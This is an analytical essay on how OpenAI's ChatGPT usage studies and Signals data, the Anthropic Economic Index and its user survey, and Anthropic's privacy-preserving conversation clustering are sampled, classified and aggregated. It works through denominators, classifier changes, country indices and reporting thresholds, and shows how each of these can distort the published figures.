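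Comparisons between age groups are less vulnerable, because they don't depend on how many people in each group gave their age. About 23% of messages from users under 26 were related to work. The share rose with age until 66, then dropped to 16%. These figures could still be wrong if people who disclose their age use ChatGPT differently from those who don't.

An outside vendor collected publicly available information about roughly 130,000 users, including their occupation, industry, seniority and highest degree. Chatterji and colleagues could combine this information with their classified messages only in a data clean room, a restricted computing environment where two parties run agreed calculations on their joined data without seeing each other's records. A committee of six co-authors and the data partner had to approve each query. The partner also required every reported group to contain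 at least 100 users. If the subset had included 99 anaesthetists, they would have appeared only in a broader group, such as medical professionals.

The 130,000 are the users whom the vendor matched. The paper's account of the method doesn't include how many users the vendor tried to match, so readers can't calculate a match rate from it. People with a public record of their job and degree are probably more likely to be office workers or professionals than ChatGPT's users as a whole. Chatterji and colleagues warn that the subset may not be representative.

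The results suggest that they were right to. The blog post quotes the share of work-related messages for each level of education and each group of occupations:

| Group | Work-related messages |
|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 37% |
| Bachelor's degree | 46% |
| Some graduate education | 48% |
| Computer-related occupations | 57% |
| Management and business | 50% |
| Engineering and science | 48% |
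| Other professional occupations | 44% |
| Non-professional occupations | 40% |

In the main sample, the classifier labelled about 366,000 of 1.1 million messages (33%) as work. Every group in the table has a higher share, which would be impossible if the matched users were a random selection of all users and their messages had been sampled in the same way. Long work conversations may account for part of the gap, since the main sample takes only one message from each conversation. The rest would have to come from people with a public job record using ChatGPT more for work than other users do.

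The differences between groups still have some value. Graduates plausibly do use ChatGPT more for work, though the gaps by education shrink by about half once Chatterji and colleagues adjust for other characteristics. But the 40% can't be taken as the work share of all non-professional workers who use ChatGPT, because a warehouse worker with a public career profile may be quite unlike one without. Nobody can repeat the check on the same records, since the vendor deleted them when the study ended.

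### How work use could triple while its share fell

The study's best-known result is that the share of work-related messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans fell. Its first table gives average daily messages, in millions, for the week ending 26 June in each year. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 (47%) | 716 (27%) | 3.4 times |
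| Non-work | 238 (53%) | 1,911 (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 | 2,627 | 5.8 times |

People sent 3.4 times as many work messages as a year before, but work's share of all messages fell because non-work messages grew faster. Total messages grew 5.8 times, so work's share went from 47% to about 27% (47% × 3.4 / 5.8). To keep work's share at 47%, people would have had to send about 1,240 million work messages a day.

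The counts also don't measure how much work a typical user does with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and almost 350 million a year later. If the June 2024 number was between those two, each weekly user sent an average of 0.6 to 2.1 work messages a day. In June 2025, with around 700 million users, the average was about 1.0. So the table is consistent with either a rise or a fall in work messages per person.

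Only the totals in this table are exact counts. Chatterji and colleagues estimated the split between work and other messages from the classified sample, which leaves out the people and conversations listed above, and then applied it to the message volume of all consumer plans. If, for example, a fifth of the messages in June 2025 came from those excluded people and conversations, and half of that fifth concerned work, the true work share would be 32%, or about 836 million messages a day. Sampling one message per conversation adds further error if work conversations differ in length from others.

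Neither problem is likely to reverse the finding that non-work use grew faster than work use. For that to happen, the excluded or under-counted messages would have to make up a large part of the total and have shifted strongly towards work within a year.

The work share fell mainly because usage changed within each group of users who signed up around the same time, and less because newcomers used ChatGPT differently from early adopters. Chatterji and colleagues followed these groups over time. Later groups sent a larger share of non-work messages, but that share also rose among people who had joined by June 2024, and it stayed close to the share for all users.

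Chatterji and colleagues interpret this as people changing how they use ChatGPT. The test supports that only for people's consumer accounts. It can't distinguish someone who found new personal uses from an employee who moved their work to an Enterprise plan, since both signed up long ago and both now send a larger share of personal messages from their consumer accounts. Chatterji and colleagues suggest a similar move to explain why the share of Technical Help, the category that contains programming, fell from 12% to about 5% in a year. Programmers may have switched to the API, to coding assistants in their editors and to agents such as Codex. The paper doesn't extend this explanation to work in general, though it would apply there too. OpenAI would have to follow the same people across their personal and company accounts to settle the question.

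### What OpenAI Signals adds

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Signals, the continuation of the study (OpenAI, 2026). The latest edition, from October, covers the three plans in the 2025 study and a fourth called Go. By August, OpenAI said that more than 1 billion people used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which describes the February edition, says that the company now samples messages directly, without picking a conversation first, and that this changes some of the reported shares. Long conversations now count in proportion to their length. For the February edition, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages from each month, or 1.8 million in all.

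The new figures should therefore not be read as a continuation of the old series. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports from the October edition that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests, presumably between July 2024 and September 2026, the first and last months of the data. Both figures are higher than the study's, which were 47% for June 2024 and 27% for June 2025. One would expect this if work conversations are longer than others and now get their full weight, so the difference between 27% and 32.2% may not reflect a recovery in work use.

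By contrast, information-seeking has a smaller share in Signals, at about one message in five. The study put it at 24% of use in mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the rise in Signals is smaller than in the earlier data. People often need only one message to look something up, so the old method would have overstated such use. The difference could also come from a change in habits after mid-2025 or a revision to OpenAI's classifier. Comparing the two methods for the same month would show how much the sampling matters.

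Signals has most of the same gaps as the study. The February edition again excluded people who had opted out of training, self-reported minors, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. In the notes, OpenAI describes the messages as coming from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. Taken literally, this would also exclude adults who never gave an age, whom the 2025 study included. But OpenAI lists a missing age as a reason for exclusion only for the tables by age group, so it isn't clear whether the other tables also left these adults out.

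The same notes are more precise about gender than the study was. A name counts as masculine or feminine only if more than 95% of people with that name are of that gender. This makes errors rarer but leaves more people unclassified. Signals also reports each group's share of messages, whereas the study reported each group's share of weekly users, so the Signals tables can't extend the study's 52% figure for feminine names.

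Signals does give more geographic detail than the study. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announces figures on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, or up to 16,500 combinations of country and activity. At the February rate of 100,000 messages a month, each combination would contain an average of six messages, only about two of them concerning work. OpenAI may have enlarged the sample or combined several months for this release. In the notes to the February edition, OpenAI already warns that figures for small groups vary more. The figures also contain random noise that OpenAI adds to protect privacy.

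### What the study of organisations adds

Work on company accounts is the gap that OpenAI acknowledges most readily. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and administer centrally. The records cover organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026.

To compare types of worker, they needed to know each organisation's industry and at least some of its employees' job titles. They looked at each organisation 26 weeks after it adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, so that all were at the same stage. This left 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. The analysis of tasks covers 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages, because the classifier's labels begin only on 30 October 2025. The data end in March 2026, so under the 26-week rule these organisations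 must have adopted the product between about May and September 2025. Earlier adopters, who might use it differently, are missing from the task analysis.

The job titles come from the organisations' own administrative records, which are better evidence than public profiles but still incomplete. At the average firm, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly active users, individual contributors 15%, senior individual contributors 14%, executives 10% and early-career workers 7%. Most of the remaining 30% presumably had no usable title. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues don't know how many employees of each kind a firm has, so they can't work out from the 24% what proportion of managers and directors use ChatGPT.

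They do test how unusual the adopters are among American public companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for companies they couldn't match to an Enterprise account. Some of these unmatched companies may use other AI products. The comparison excludes small private firms.

The study strengthens the case that leaving out company accounts biases the consumer figures. More than half of active Enterprise users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. But the study doesn't provide enough to correct the consumer figures, which would require the ratio of Enterprise to consumer messages and the same categories for both. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues use a different list of tasks and report growth in Enterprise use relative to June 2025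 instead of total volumes.

Enterprise use has also changed since the study's data end. Until March 2026, nearly all the text that Enterprise customers generated came from ChatGPT and similar tools rather than agents. In June, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the tokens these customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent can generate many tokens from a single request, so this doesn't mean that 64% of requests went to Codex. But almost three quarters of the messages in agentic use concerned coding or operating systems and agents, work that the consumer data leave out entirely.

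Some organisational use has no published figures of this kind. *How Organizations Use AI* covers only the Enterprise plan, so neither it nor Signals includes a small firm on the Business plan or a university on the Education plan.

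## Whose conversations does the Anthropic Economic Index count?

Up to the January 2026 edition, the chat samples behind the Anthropic Economic Index came only from individual accounts, so they missed the same kind of business use as OpenAI's consumer data. Since September 2025 the Index has also covered the first-party API, where some of that use takes place. Anthropic has changed the products covered, the classifier and the sampling method, so the same percentage can mean different things in different editions.

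### What each edition sampled

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) launched the Index with chats from the Free and Pro plans. The September edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), added API use and the first figures by country. The January edition, which has the same title (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), added chats from Max, a more expensive individual plan.

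| Edition | Dates sampled | Chat sample | API sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16–23 December 2024 for the task figures | 1 million conversations, Free and Pro | None |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Claude.ai conversations | None |
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | 1 million conversations, Free and Pro | 1 million records from August |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million conversations, Free, Pro and Max | 1 million records |
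| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million conversations | 1 million records, many from Claude Code |
| June 2026 | Every day in spring 2026 | A slice of each day's chat and Cowork sessions | A slice of each day's traffic, with Claude Code shown separately |

The June edition was still the latest on Anthropic's data page in mid-November 2026.

Handa and colleagues say the first edition covers over four million conversations, but they probably counted some more than once. They list a sample for each analysis, and these add up to at least 4.5 million. Three analyses each use a million conversations from the same week in December. If those are the same million, the samples contain at most about 2.5 million different conversations.

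The first edition left out the Team and Enterprise plans and the API because its subject was individual use. The September and January editions cover only individual plans and the API, so they leave out chats that employees have with Claude through a company's Enterprise plan. Those two editions also exclude chats that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations, so they can't show how often people try to misuse Claude.

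In September, Appel and colleagues drew the API sample from customers who account for roughly half of first-party API usage. If coding made up 44% of these customers' traffic and 64% of other customers' traffic, the published share would be 10 points too low. The sample also excludes usage of Claude through another company's cloud service.

Chats and API records are also different units. An API record is a single prompt and its reply, because the data doesn't link it to earlier exchanges. A chat with ten replies therefore counts once, while the same conversation through the API could count ten times.

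### How a conversation gets an occupation

O*NET, the American database of occupations, contains 19,530 task statements, too many to fit into one prompt, so Handa and colleagues arranged the tasks in a tree. They grouped tasks with similar wording and had Claude propose broader categories for each group, which gave them 474 middle-level categories and 12 at the top.

A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first decided whether each conversation was relevant to any occupation. If it was, Claude picked one of the tree's 12 top categories, then one of the roughly 40 categories below it, and finally one of the roughly 40 tasks below that. A question about a crashing script might go from information technology to debugging to "modify existing software to correct errors". Claude never had to compare all 19,530 tasks at once, but if it picked the wrong top category, it could no longer reach the right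 task.

Many tasks belong to more than one occupation. Handa and colleagues divided the conversations about each shared task equally among its occupations, so if 900 conversations matched a task that three occupations share, each occupation received 300. They didn't weight the division by how many people work in each occupation or how often they do the task.

The index classifies conversations by their content, not by the user's job, so someone planning her own diet counts towards dietitians. Handa and colleagues point out that their figures may therefore overestimate use in some occupations, since people who aren't chefs also ask how to make an omelette.

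The first edition of the Index also reports checks on two of its choices. Allowing up to three tasks per conversation gave similar results, and so did counting accounts instead of conversations. The second check matters because a few very active users dominate some topics in WildChat. Such users don't seem to have distorted the broad occupational shares in the Index's first edition. But Claude Code and Cowork didn't exist then, and a check on ordinary chats is weak evidence about products that can turn one job into hundreds of requests.

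### What is each percentage a share of?

In the first edition, computer and mathematical occupations account for 37.2% of what Handa and colleagues call "all queries". But they had already removed the conversations that Haiku classified as irrelevant to any occupation, so the 37.2% is a share of the remaining conversations. If they had removed 30% of conversations, for example, computer and mathematical occupations would account for 26% of the original total.

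Handa and colleagues classified the remaining conversations by purpose and found that 23% were not for work, although Ganguli described them to Axios as being about work. Haiku screened conversations by whether they resembled something people do in a job, and much of what people do in private life does. For example, a request for a holiday itinerary passes because travel agents write itineraries.

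The three chapters of the September edition don't mention this filter and describe their figures as shares of sampled conversations. Yet Appel and colleagues plot the first edition's 37.2% for coding on the same chart as 39.6% for March and 36.9% for August. If they had dropped the filter by then, the chart compares shares of two different totals, and coding may have grown as a share of all chats even though the line stayed almost flat.

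In the January edition, Appel and colleagues had Claude label every conversation as work, coursework or personal. On Claude.ai, 46% were work, 19% coursework and 35% personal. Readers can now calculate a category's share of all conversations or of work conversations alone. The edition's main software category contains 147,984 of the 999,875 conversations, or 15%. Claude labelled 64% of those as work, and these make up about 21% of all work conversations. A headline about how much people use Claude for software could give either 15% or 21%.

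Even within that edition, the denominator seems to vary. One chapter gives computer and mathematical tasks 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records, while the next gives 36% and 52% for the same samples. Appel and colleagues don't explain the difference, but removing roughly 6% of the conversations and 12% of the API records from the totals would produce it. They may have left out conversations that matched no task, or tasks that were too rare.

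A similar change affects the split between what Anthropic calls automation, where people hand Claude a task with little further involvement, and augmentation, where people and Claude work on the task together. The first edition reports 43% automation and 57% augmentation. The January 2026 edition reports 41% and 56% for the same period, apparently because its total includes conversations that fit neither description.

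### The country usage index

In September, Appel and colleagues introduced an index of how heavily each country uses Claude for its size. Anthropic defines it as

index = country's share of Claude usage / country's share of the working-age population

where usage means Claude.ai conversations and working age means 15 to 64. An index of 2 means twice as many conversations as the country's population would predict.

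Anthropic seems to have calculated population shares without the countries where Claude is unavailable, such as China and Russia. In the August 2025 sample, the United States had 21.6% of the conversations and an index of 3.62, which implies that it had about 6.0% of the working-age population (21.6 / 3.62). Its actual share of the world's working-age population is only a little over 4%. India's published figures imply the same exclusion. If Anthropic had used the whole world as the base, the American index would have been a little over 5.

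This choice changes every country's index by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect comparisons over time. If Anthropic made Claude available in a large country and few people there used it, every other country's index would rise, even if usage in those other countries stayed the same.

Anthropic locates each conversation by its IP address and excludes connections that appear to come from hosting services or from virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another location. The 208,200 American conversations are 21.6% of about 964,000, so about 36,000 of the million don't count towards any country. Most of those probably came through VPNs or hosting services.

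The exclusion prevents someone in an unsupported country from being counted in Singapore because her VPN has a server there. It presumably also removes some people in supported countries whose employers route their traffic through a VPN, and it can't catch every disguised connection. The remaining errors can distort the results most for small, rich countries with many data centres, where a modest number of misplaced conversations can raise the index a lot.

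The index counts conversations rather than accounts, so five friends who share a subscription contribute as many as they would with five accounts. For the same reason, the index doesn't measure how many people use Claude. Israel's index of 7 could mean that an unusually large number of Israelis use it, or that those who do are unusually active.

Chance is a bigger problem for small countries. If conversations were independent, the 95% margin of error on a country's count of n conversations would be about 1.96/√n of that count. That is 0.4% for the United States, 14% for a country with 200 conversations and 51% for one with 15. The true margins are wider, because one person often has several conversations in a week. Anthropic doesn't report any country with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts, and it ranks only countries with at least 200 conversations and US states with at least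 100.

The index is least reliable for countries with fewer than 200 conversations, which the September edition still sorts into broad tiers. A country with 100,000 people of working age needs only about 26 conversations in the sample to reach an index of 1. The September edition used the Seychelles, which has fewer working-age people than that, as an example of the lower-middle tier. In January, Appel and colleagues excluded it from all their geographic results because much of its traffic was abusive.

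Anthropic excluded Wyoming for the same reason. In September, it had kept Utah in the data despite a similar problem. Utah ranked second among the states with an index of 3.78, just behind the District of Columbia, and a notable fraction of its usage looked like coordinated abuse. Anthropic said its checks showed that this usage wasn't driving the results.

### Can one edition be compared with the next?

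Each one-week sample with published dates begins and ends on the same day of the week, so each contains exactly one weekend. This helps because personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, according to the daily data in Anthropic's June edition.

A single week can still be unusual for the time of year. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they were about as common on the 15th. If the other five days of that week had been ordinary, a one-week sample would have put tax at three times its normal share. Daily sampling solves this problem from the June edition onward, but the earlier samples still have it.

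The school calendar seems to have affected the March 2026 edition. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, which leaves work at 46% in both months. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in coursework to winter breaks in some countries. It also mentions a rise in signups that brought in more casual users.

The break can't explain the whole change. Removing enough coursework from November's conversations to bring its share down to 12% would leave personal use at 38% and work at 50%. The published shares were 42% and 46%, so personal use must also have grown relative to work. Newcomers could have caused this, since the newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. The overall share of personal use could therefore have risen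 by several points even if longtime users didn't change their habits.

People also move between products. In the March edition, Anthropic reports that the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai since August and risen by 14% in the API. Given the August shares, this is a fall from 36% to about 30% on Claude.ai and a rise from 44% to about 50% in the API. Anthropic attributes the changes to programmers moving to Claude Code, whose requests appear in the API data.

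Moving even a few coding tasks from chat to Claude Code would noticeably change the chat figures. Suppose 36 of every 100 chats are about code, and people take nine of those to Claude Code instead. Code then accounts for 27 of the remaining 91 chats, or 30%. If 12 of the original chats were about education, its share rises from 12% to 13%, even though the number of education chats hasn't changed. The nine coding tasks may also produce hundreds of API records. Someone looking only at the chat figures would conclude that programmers were losing interest in Claude, when they were actually giving it more work.

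The size of the fall is uncertain. The March edition also puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February, which would be almost no fall from August. That figure is compatible with the reported fall only if the two use different denominators.

New features can instead bring in activity from elsewhere. After Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, the share of conversations that matched the task of searching electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49%. Most of these users had presumably been searching the web with other tools for years.

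Changing the classifier can change the results even when the conversations stay the same. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the August 2025 sample and found 49% automation. When they relabelled the same sample with Sonnet 3.7, the model behind the previous edition, they found 45%. This supports their conclusion that automation had increased since the first edition, though by less than the headline figure suggests.

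The next edition reported that automation had fallen from 49% in August to 45% in November, and that augmentation was "again dominant". By then the classifier had changed to Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues mention this in a footnote and describe the effects of such changes as modest, but the fall they report is the same size as the difference between two classifiers on identical data. Some of the fall may well be real, because one component of automation, delegating a whole task with minimal back-and-forth, fell further, from 39% to 32%. Labelling the November sample with Sonnet 4 would show how much of the fall is real.

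Some of the Index's figures are cumulative, so they cannot fall. In the first edition, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. By January 2026 the figure was 49%, but Appel and colleagues calculated it by combining all the editions so far, so a task that reached the minimum of 15 conversations in any one sample still counts in later editions.

This raises the figure even if usage never changes. In a sample of a million conversations, a task that comes up 10 times on average will appear 15 or more times by chance in about 8% of samples. Over four independent samples, the probability that it reaches 15 at least once is roughly 29%. Part of the increase from 36% to 49% must therefore come from drawing more samples. A fair comparison would apply the same minimum to a single sample from each edition.

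Sample size can matter in the same way. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI like Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity. When Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million conversations and the same minimum of 15 conversations per task, the result was about 5 points, because many more rare tasks met it. They then raised the minimum to 200 and got 1.8 again. They say they chose 200 because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement between the two estimates isn't independent evidence for either.

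Comparisons between American states suffer from random error as well. Appel and colleagues estimated how quickly usage per person was evening out across states with the equation

ln(indexₜ) = α + β ln(indexₜ₋₁) + error

where t and t − 1 are three months apart. If β is 1, states keep their relative positions, and the further it is below 1, the faster they converge. The simplest estimate was 0.77, which would close 90% of the gap in a little over two years.

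But a state whose index was too high by chance in August would probably have a lower one in November, which looks like convergence even if nothing has changed. To reduce this problem, Appel and colleagues predicted each state's August index from the occupations of its workers, which don't depend on which conversations were sampled. β then rose to 0.89, which implies convergence in almost five years. With the February data, Anthropic revised its range from 2–5 years to 5–9 years. Abuse in Utah may also have distorted the first estimate, since abusive traffic can disappear from one sample to the next and make the states look more equal.

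### The survey of Claude users

Conversation data can't show who the users are or what they think about AI, so Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and published the first results in the June edition. It invited a random sample of users and linked respondents' answers to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. For each person, it sampled up to 20 sessions from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. It dropped everyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

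Anthropic invites users at random rather than choosing its respondents, but the people who answer aren't necessarily typical. The five-session minimum then removes occasional users. Someone who asks Claude for a recipe every other weekend would be very unlikely to qualify, as would anyone who answered in April but had stopped using Claude by mid-May. Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population. It also doesn't represent all Claude users, since it leaves out those who use Claude least.

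About 30% of the respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers. Another 23% are in management, compared with 7% of American workers. The respondents live in many countries, but Anthropic compares them only with American workers, so some of the gap may come from where they live.

Only 12% of the linked respondents are women, but the share among all Claude users could differ, because women may have been less likely to answer or to reach five sessions. The imbalance affects the survey's other results because, among people in similar occupations, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. The share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 points lower. If half of Claude's users were women and these differences held for all users, the survey would overstate the average user's share of automated sessions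 by almost 3 points.

The bias could be larger for opinion questions. Over a third of respondents think AI could handle most or nearly all of their work within a year, and 10% think it likely or very likely that they will lose their job in that time. People who tried Claude, found it useless for their work and left would probably have answered the first question differently, but the survey could not include them.

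## What does privacy-preserving classification remove?

Anthropic and OpenAI have language models read users' conversations and pass on only short summaries or labels, which the companies aggregate and publish. This protects users but discards information that outsiders would need to answer some questions.

### How Anthropic Insights groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system under its old name, and Anthropic still refers researchers to the paper. In one of its examples, taken from WildChat, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question, ending in "(1 Point)", about the American colonists' complaints against England.

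The process starts with a random sample of conversations. Sometimes Anthropic samples conversations directly, so each is equally likely to be chosen. At other times it samples Claude's replies and keeps only the latest sampled reply from each conversation, along with everything before it. This second method makes long conversations more likely to appear and discards anything after the chosen reply.

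Claude then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. Some facets have fixed options, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is, and Anthropic tallies the answers. Open-ended facets, such as what the user wants Claude to do, need several more steps.

For an open-ended facet, Claude writes an answer of at most two sentences, in English whatever language the user wrote in. It has instructions to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns, but doesn't always follow them. One published summary names the game Minecraft. In the summary of the colonists question, the user wants help with multiple-choice questions about historical events. The summary leaves out "(1 Point)", the only sign that the user may have been taking a graded quiz, so anyone working from the summaries couldn't tell possible cheating from ordinary revision.

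Next, an embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get similar coordinates. An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats these steps until little changes. The aim is to make

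Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − cᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where eᵢ is the position of summary i and cᵢ is the centre of the cluster it belongs to. There can be many thousands of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact number secret because people planning coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

A larger Claude model then names and describes each cluster. In the 2024 version, it received 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. If a use makes up 2% of a large cluster, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 summaries from the cluster mentions it (0.98⁵⁰). Even if one does, the cluster's name probably won't, because the model has instructions to choose a name that fits most of the summaries. The quiz question ended up under "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics", which covers both students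 answering quizzes and teachers writing them.

Finally, the system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Claude rates how private each description is, and the system removes those that could identify someone. It arranges the remaining clusters under broader headings. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every description before sharing it with outside researchers, and redacted or removed a few.

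### How OpenAI assigns fixed labels

Chatterji and colleagues classified individual ChatGPT messages rather than clusters. They took one message from each conversation and included up to ten earlier messages as context. A message containing only "10 more" can't be classified alone, but it makes sense after a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

Privacy Filter, an internal language model, first removed personal details. The researchers then cut each message to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, because long texts can make classification less reliable. If they kept the beginning of each message, a question typed after a long pasted contract would be lost.

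GPT-5-mini then assigned each message labels from fixed lists. The researchers used one prompt to classify whether the message was likely to be part of someone's work and another to assign it to one of 24 topics. The most detailed list contained 333 work activities, adapted from O*NET. The researchers saw only the labels and published the share of messages with each one.

Like Anthropic's summaries, these labels discard the user's wording. They also leave out most of what happened after the sampled message. The classifier received the next two messages only when it was labeling how satisfied users seemed.

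A fixed list also limits what we can learn from the data. The 24 topics include health and cooking, but not law or personal finance. A tenant's question about an eviction notice would presumably count as how-to advice or a request for specific information, so the topic figures can't show how often people ask ChatGPT for legal help.

Clusters can reveal uses that nobody thought to list. Tamkin and colleagues found one cluster of conversations in which people wanted Claude to run a tabletop role-playing game, and another about interpreting dreams. But cluster sizes are a poor way to measure trends. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), two runs on the same data produce different clusters. For example, one run might put 5% of conversations in a single cluster about job applications, while another splits them into a 3% cluster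 about CVs and a 2% cluster about cover letters. A reader who compared only the largest clusters might think that interest in job applications had fallen.

Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what those categories contain. The Economic Index already uses a fixed list, O*NET's tasks, for its main figures, but Handa and colleagues treated each task as a cluster, so the minimum cluster sizes applied to tasks too.

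They also assigned whole clusters, rather than individual conversations, to O*NET tasks. When the clusters were large, the shares of broad occupational groups were much the same. Grouping conversations therefore has little effect on comparisons between, say, programming and teaching. The result is less reassuring about rare uses, which large clusters are most likely to hide.

### Second topics and repeat users

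Anthropic assigns each conversation to only one cluster per facet, but it estimates that, as of May 2026, roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics. If someone asked for help with a spreadsheet and then mentioned that she was dreading a meeting with her boss, the conversation would probably count as spreadsheet work, and the topic figures would not include her worry.

Assigning each conversation to only one topic affects small topics most. Suppose personal worries are the assigned topic in 2% of conversations but also come up in another 3% that are assigned to other topics. The published figure would be 2%, although people discuss such worries in 5% of conversations. If 10% of conversations cover several topics, the share that touch on any given topic can be up to 10 points higher than the published figure. That difference could matter a great deal for a topic at 2%, but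 much less for one at 35%.

OpenAI's method captures second topics better because it samples individual messages. If three of a conversation's ten messages are about the boss, the sample has a 30% chance of including one of them. Over many conversations, second topics therefore appear roughly in proportion to their share of messages. But the data can't show that the same person raised both topics in one conversation.

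Researchers can ask how a conversation unfolds if they plan the question in advance. For example, they can define a facet that records whether Claude disagrees with the user at any point. But if they think of a new question after seeing a cluster, they need another run to answer it.

Both companies also publish little that shows which conversations came from the same person. Anthropic Insights reports how many conversations are in each cluster, but not how many people had them, so a cluster about loneliness could come from many people or from a few who return to the subject every evening.

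The companies can link conversations internally. Anthropic did so for its survey of Claude users, and OpenAI followed groups of users over time. But each study in Anthropic's pilot drew its own random sample from a limited period, partly so that outsiders couldn't identify people by combining studies. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it supported research that follows users over time.

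### Why small categories disappear

The aggregation threshold, T, is the minimum size of a category. If a use accounts for a share p of the n conversations in a sample, it will appear about n × p times. The use can have its own category only if n × p is at least T, so p must be at least about T / n.

With a hypothetical threshold of 100 and a sample of 250,000 conversations, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot, only uses that account for at least one conversation in 2,500 would normally reach the threshold.

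| How common the use is | Expected conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | Too few to report |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 worldwide | Reported |
| 1 in 1,000, split evenly among 50 countries | 5 per country | Too few to report for any country |

To report the second use separately for all 50 countries, Anthropic would need a sample of at least 5 million conversations.

A use close to the threshold can also appear in the published figures or drop out of them by chance, as happens with rare tasks in the Economic Index.

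The company withholds the small count if the categories are fixed, but with clusters, the 25 conversations would more likely end up in a larger group with a more general name. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, even if they concern different activities. The conversations still count towards the total, but readers can't see them separately.

The companies have published only some of their actual thresholds.

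| Figures | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Clusters in Anthropic Insights | Both conversations and accounts, but the numbers are not public |
| Tasks in the Economic Index | 15 conversations |
| Countries in the Economic Index | 15 conversations and five accounts; 200 conversations to be ranked |
| US states in the Economic Index | 100 conversations to be ranked |
| OpenAI's figures by occupation and education | 100 users |

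If a task must appear in at least 15 conversations to be shown, then in a sample of a million it needs to account for only about one conversation in 67,000. The Index can show much rarer tasks than the hypothetical example suggests. But for a country with only 1,000 conversations in the sample, the same minimum would hide any task below 1.5%.

Readers can't always tell how much data the thresholds removed. The Index's data files use the value "not_classified" both for data withheld for privacy and for data that Claude couldn't classify, according to the copy of their documentation on the data site Baselight. A large "not_classified" share could mean that many people had unusual requests, or that Claude couldn't classify many ordinary requests.

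A use that makes up a tiny share of messages can still involve many people. In July 2025, one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages amounted to about 1.8 million messages a week. Most people would consider those messages important if they came from people considering suicide or looking for help with a crime. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't suited to finding rare but serious uses, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

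Outsiders who want to study such uses have only the data that passes the thresholds. To estimate how many requests to Claude concern the biology of pathogens, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) searches the names of the Index's most detailed topic clusters for parts of words, such as "virus", "genom" and "neuro". The matching clusters held 0.85% of conversations, compared with 2.98% for biology of any kind.

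The true share could be much lower, because the search terms would also match clusters about neuroscience or inherited traits. It could also be higher, because the search misses questions about viruses in clusters with names like "help with science homework". The cluster names also don't show how many of those requests were dangerous, which a biosecurity expert would most want to know.

Anthropic doesn't face this limit when it looks for abuse. According to its article *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a separate version of the system can link results back to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff can see them. That version has no minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. A kind of misuse missing from the public figures may be rare, hidden in a larger category,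 or known only to Anthropic's safety staff.

Small language groups lose detail in much the same way. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are in Georgian. A sample of 250,000 would contain 250 of them, and with a threshold of 100, a topic could be reported for Georgian only if it made up at least 40% of those conversations. For a language with 10% of the conversations, the same threshold would allow topics as small as 0.4% of its conversations. Readers would learn a lot about how people use Claude in the larger language, but perhaps only the most common use in Georgian.

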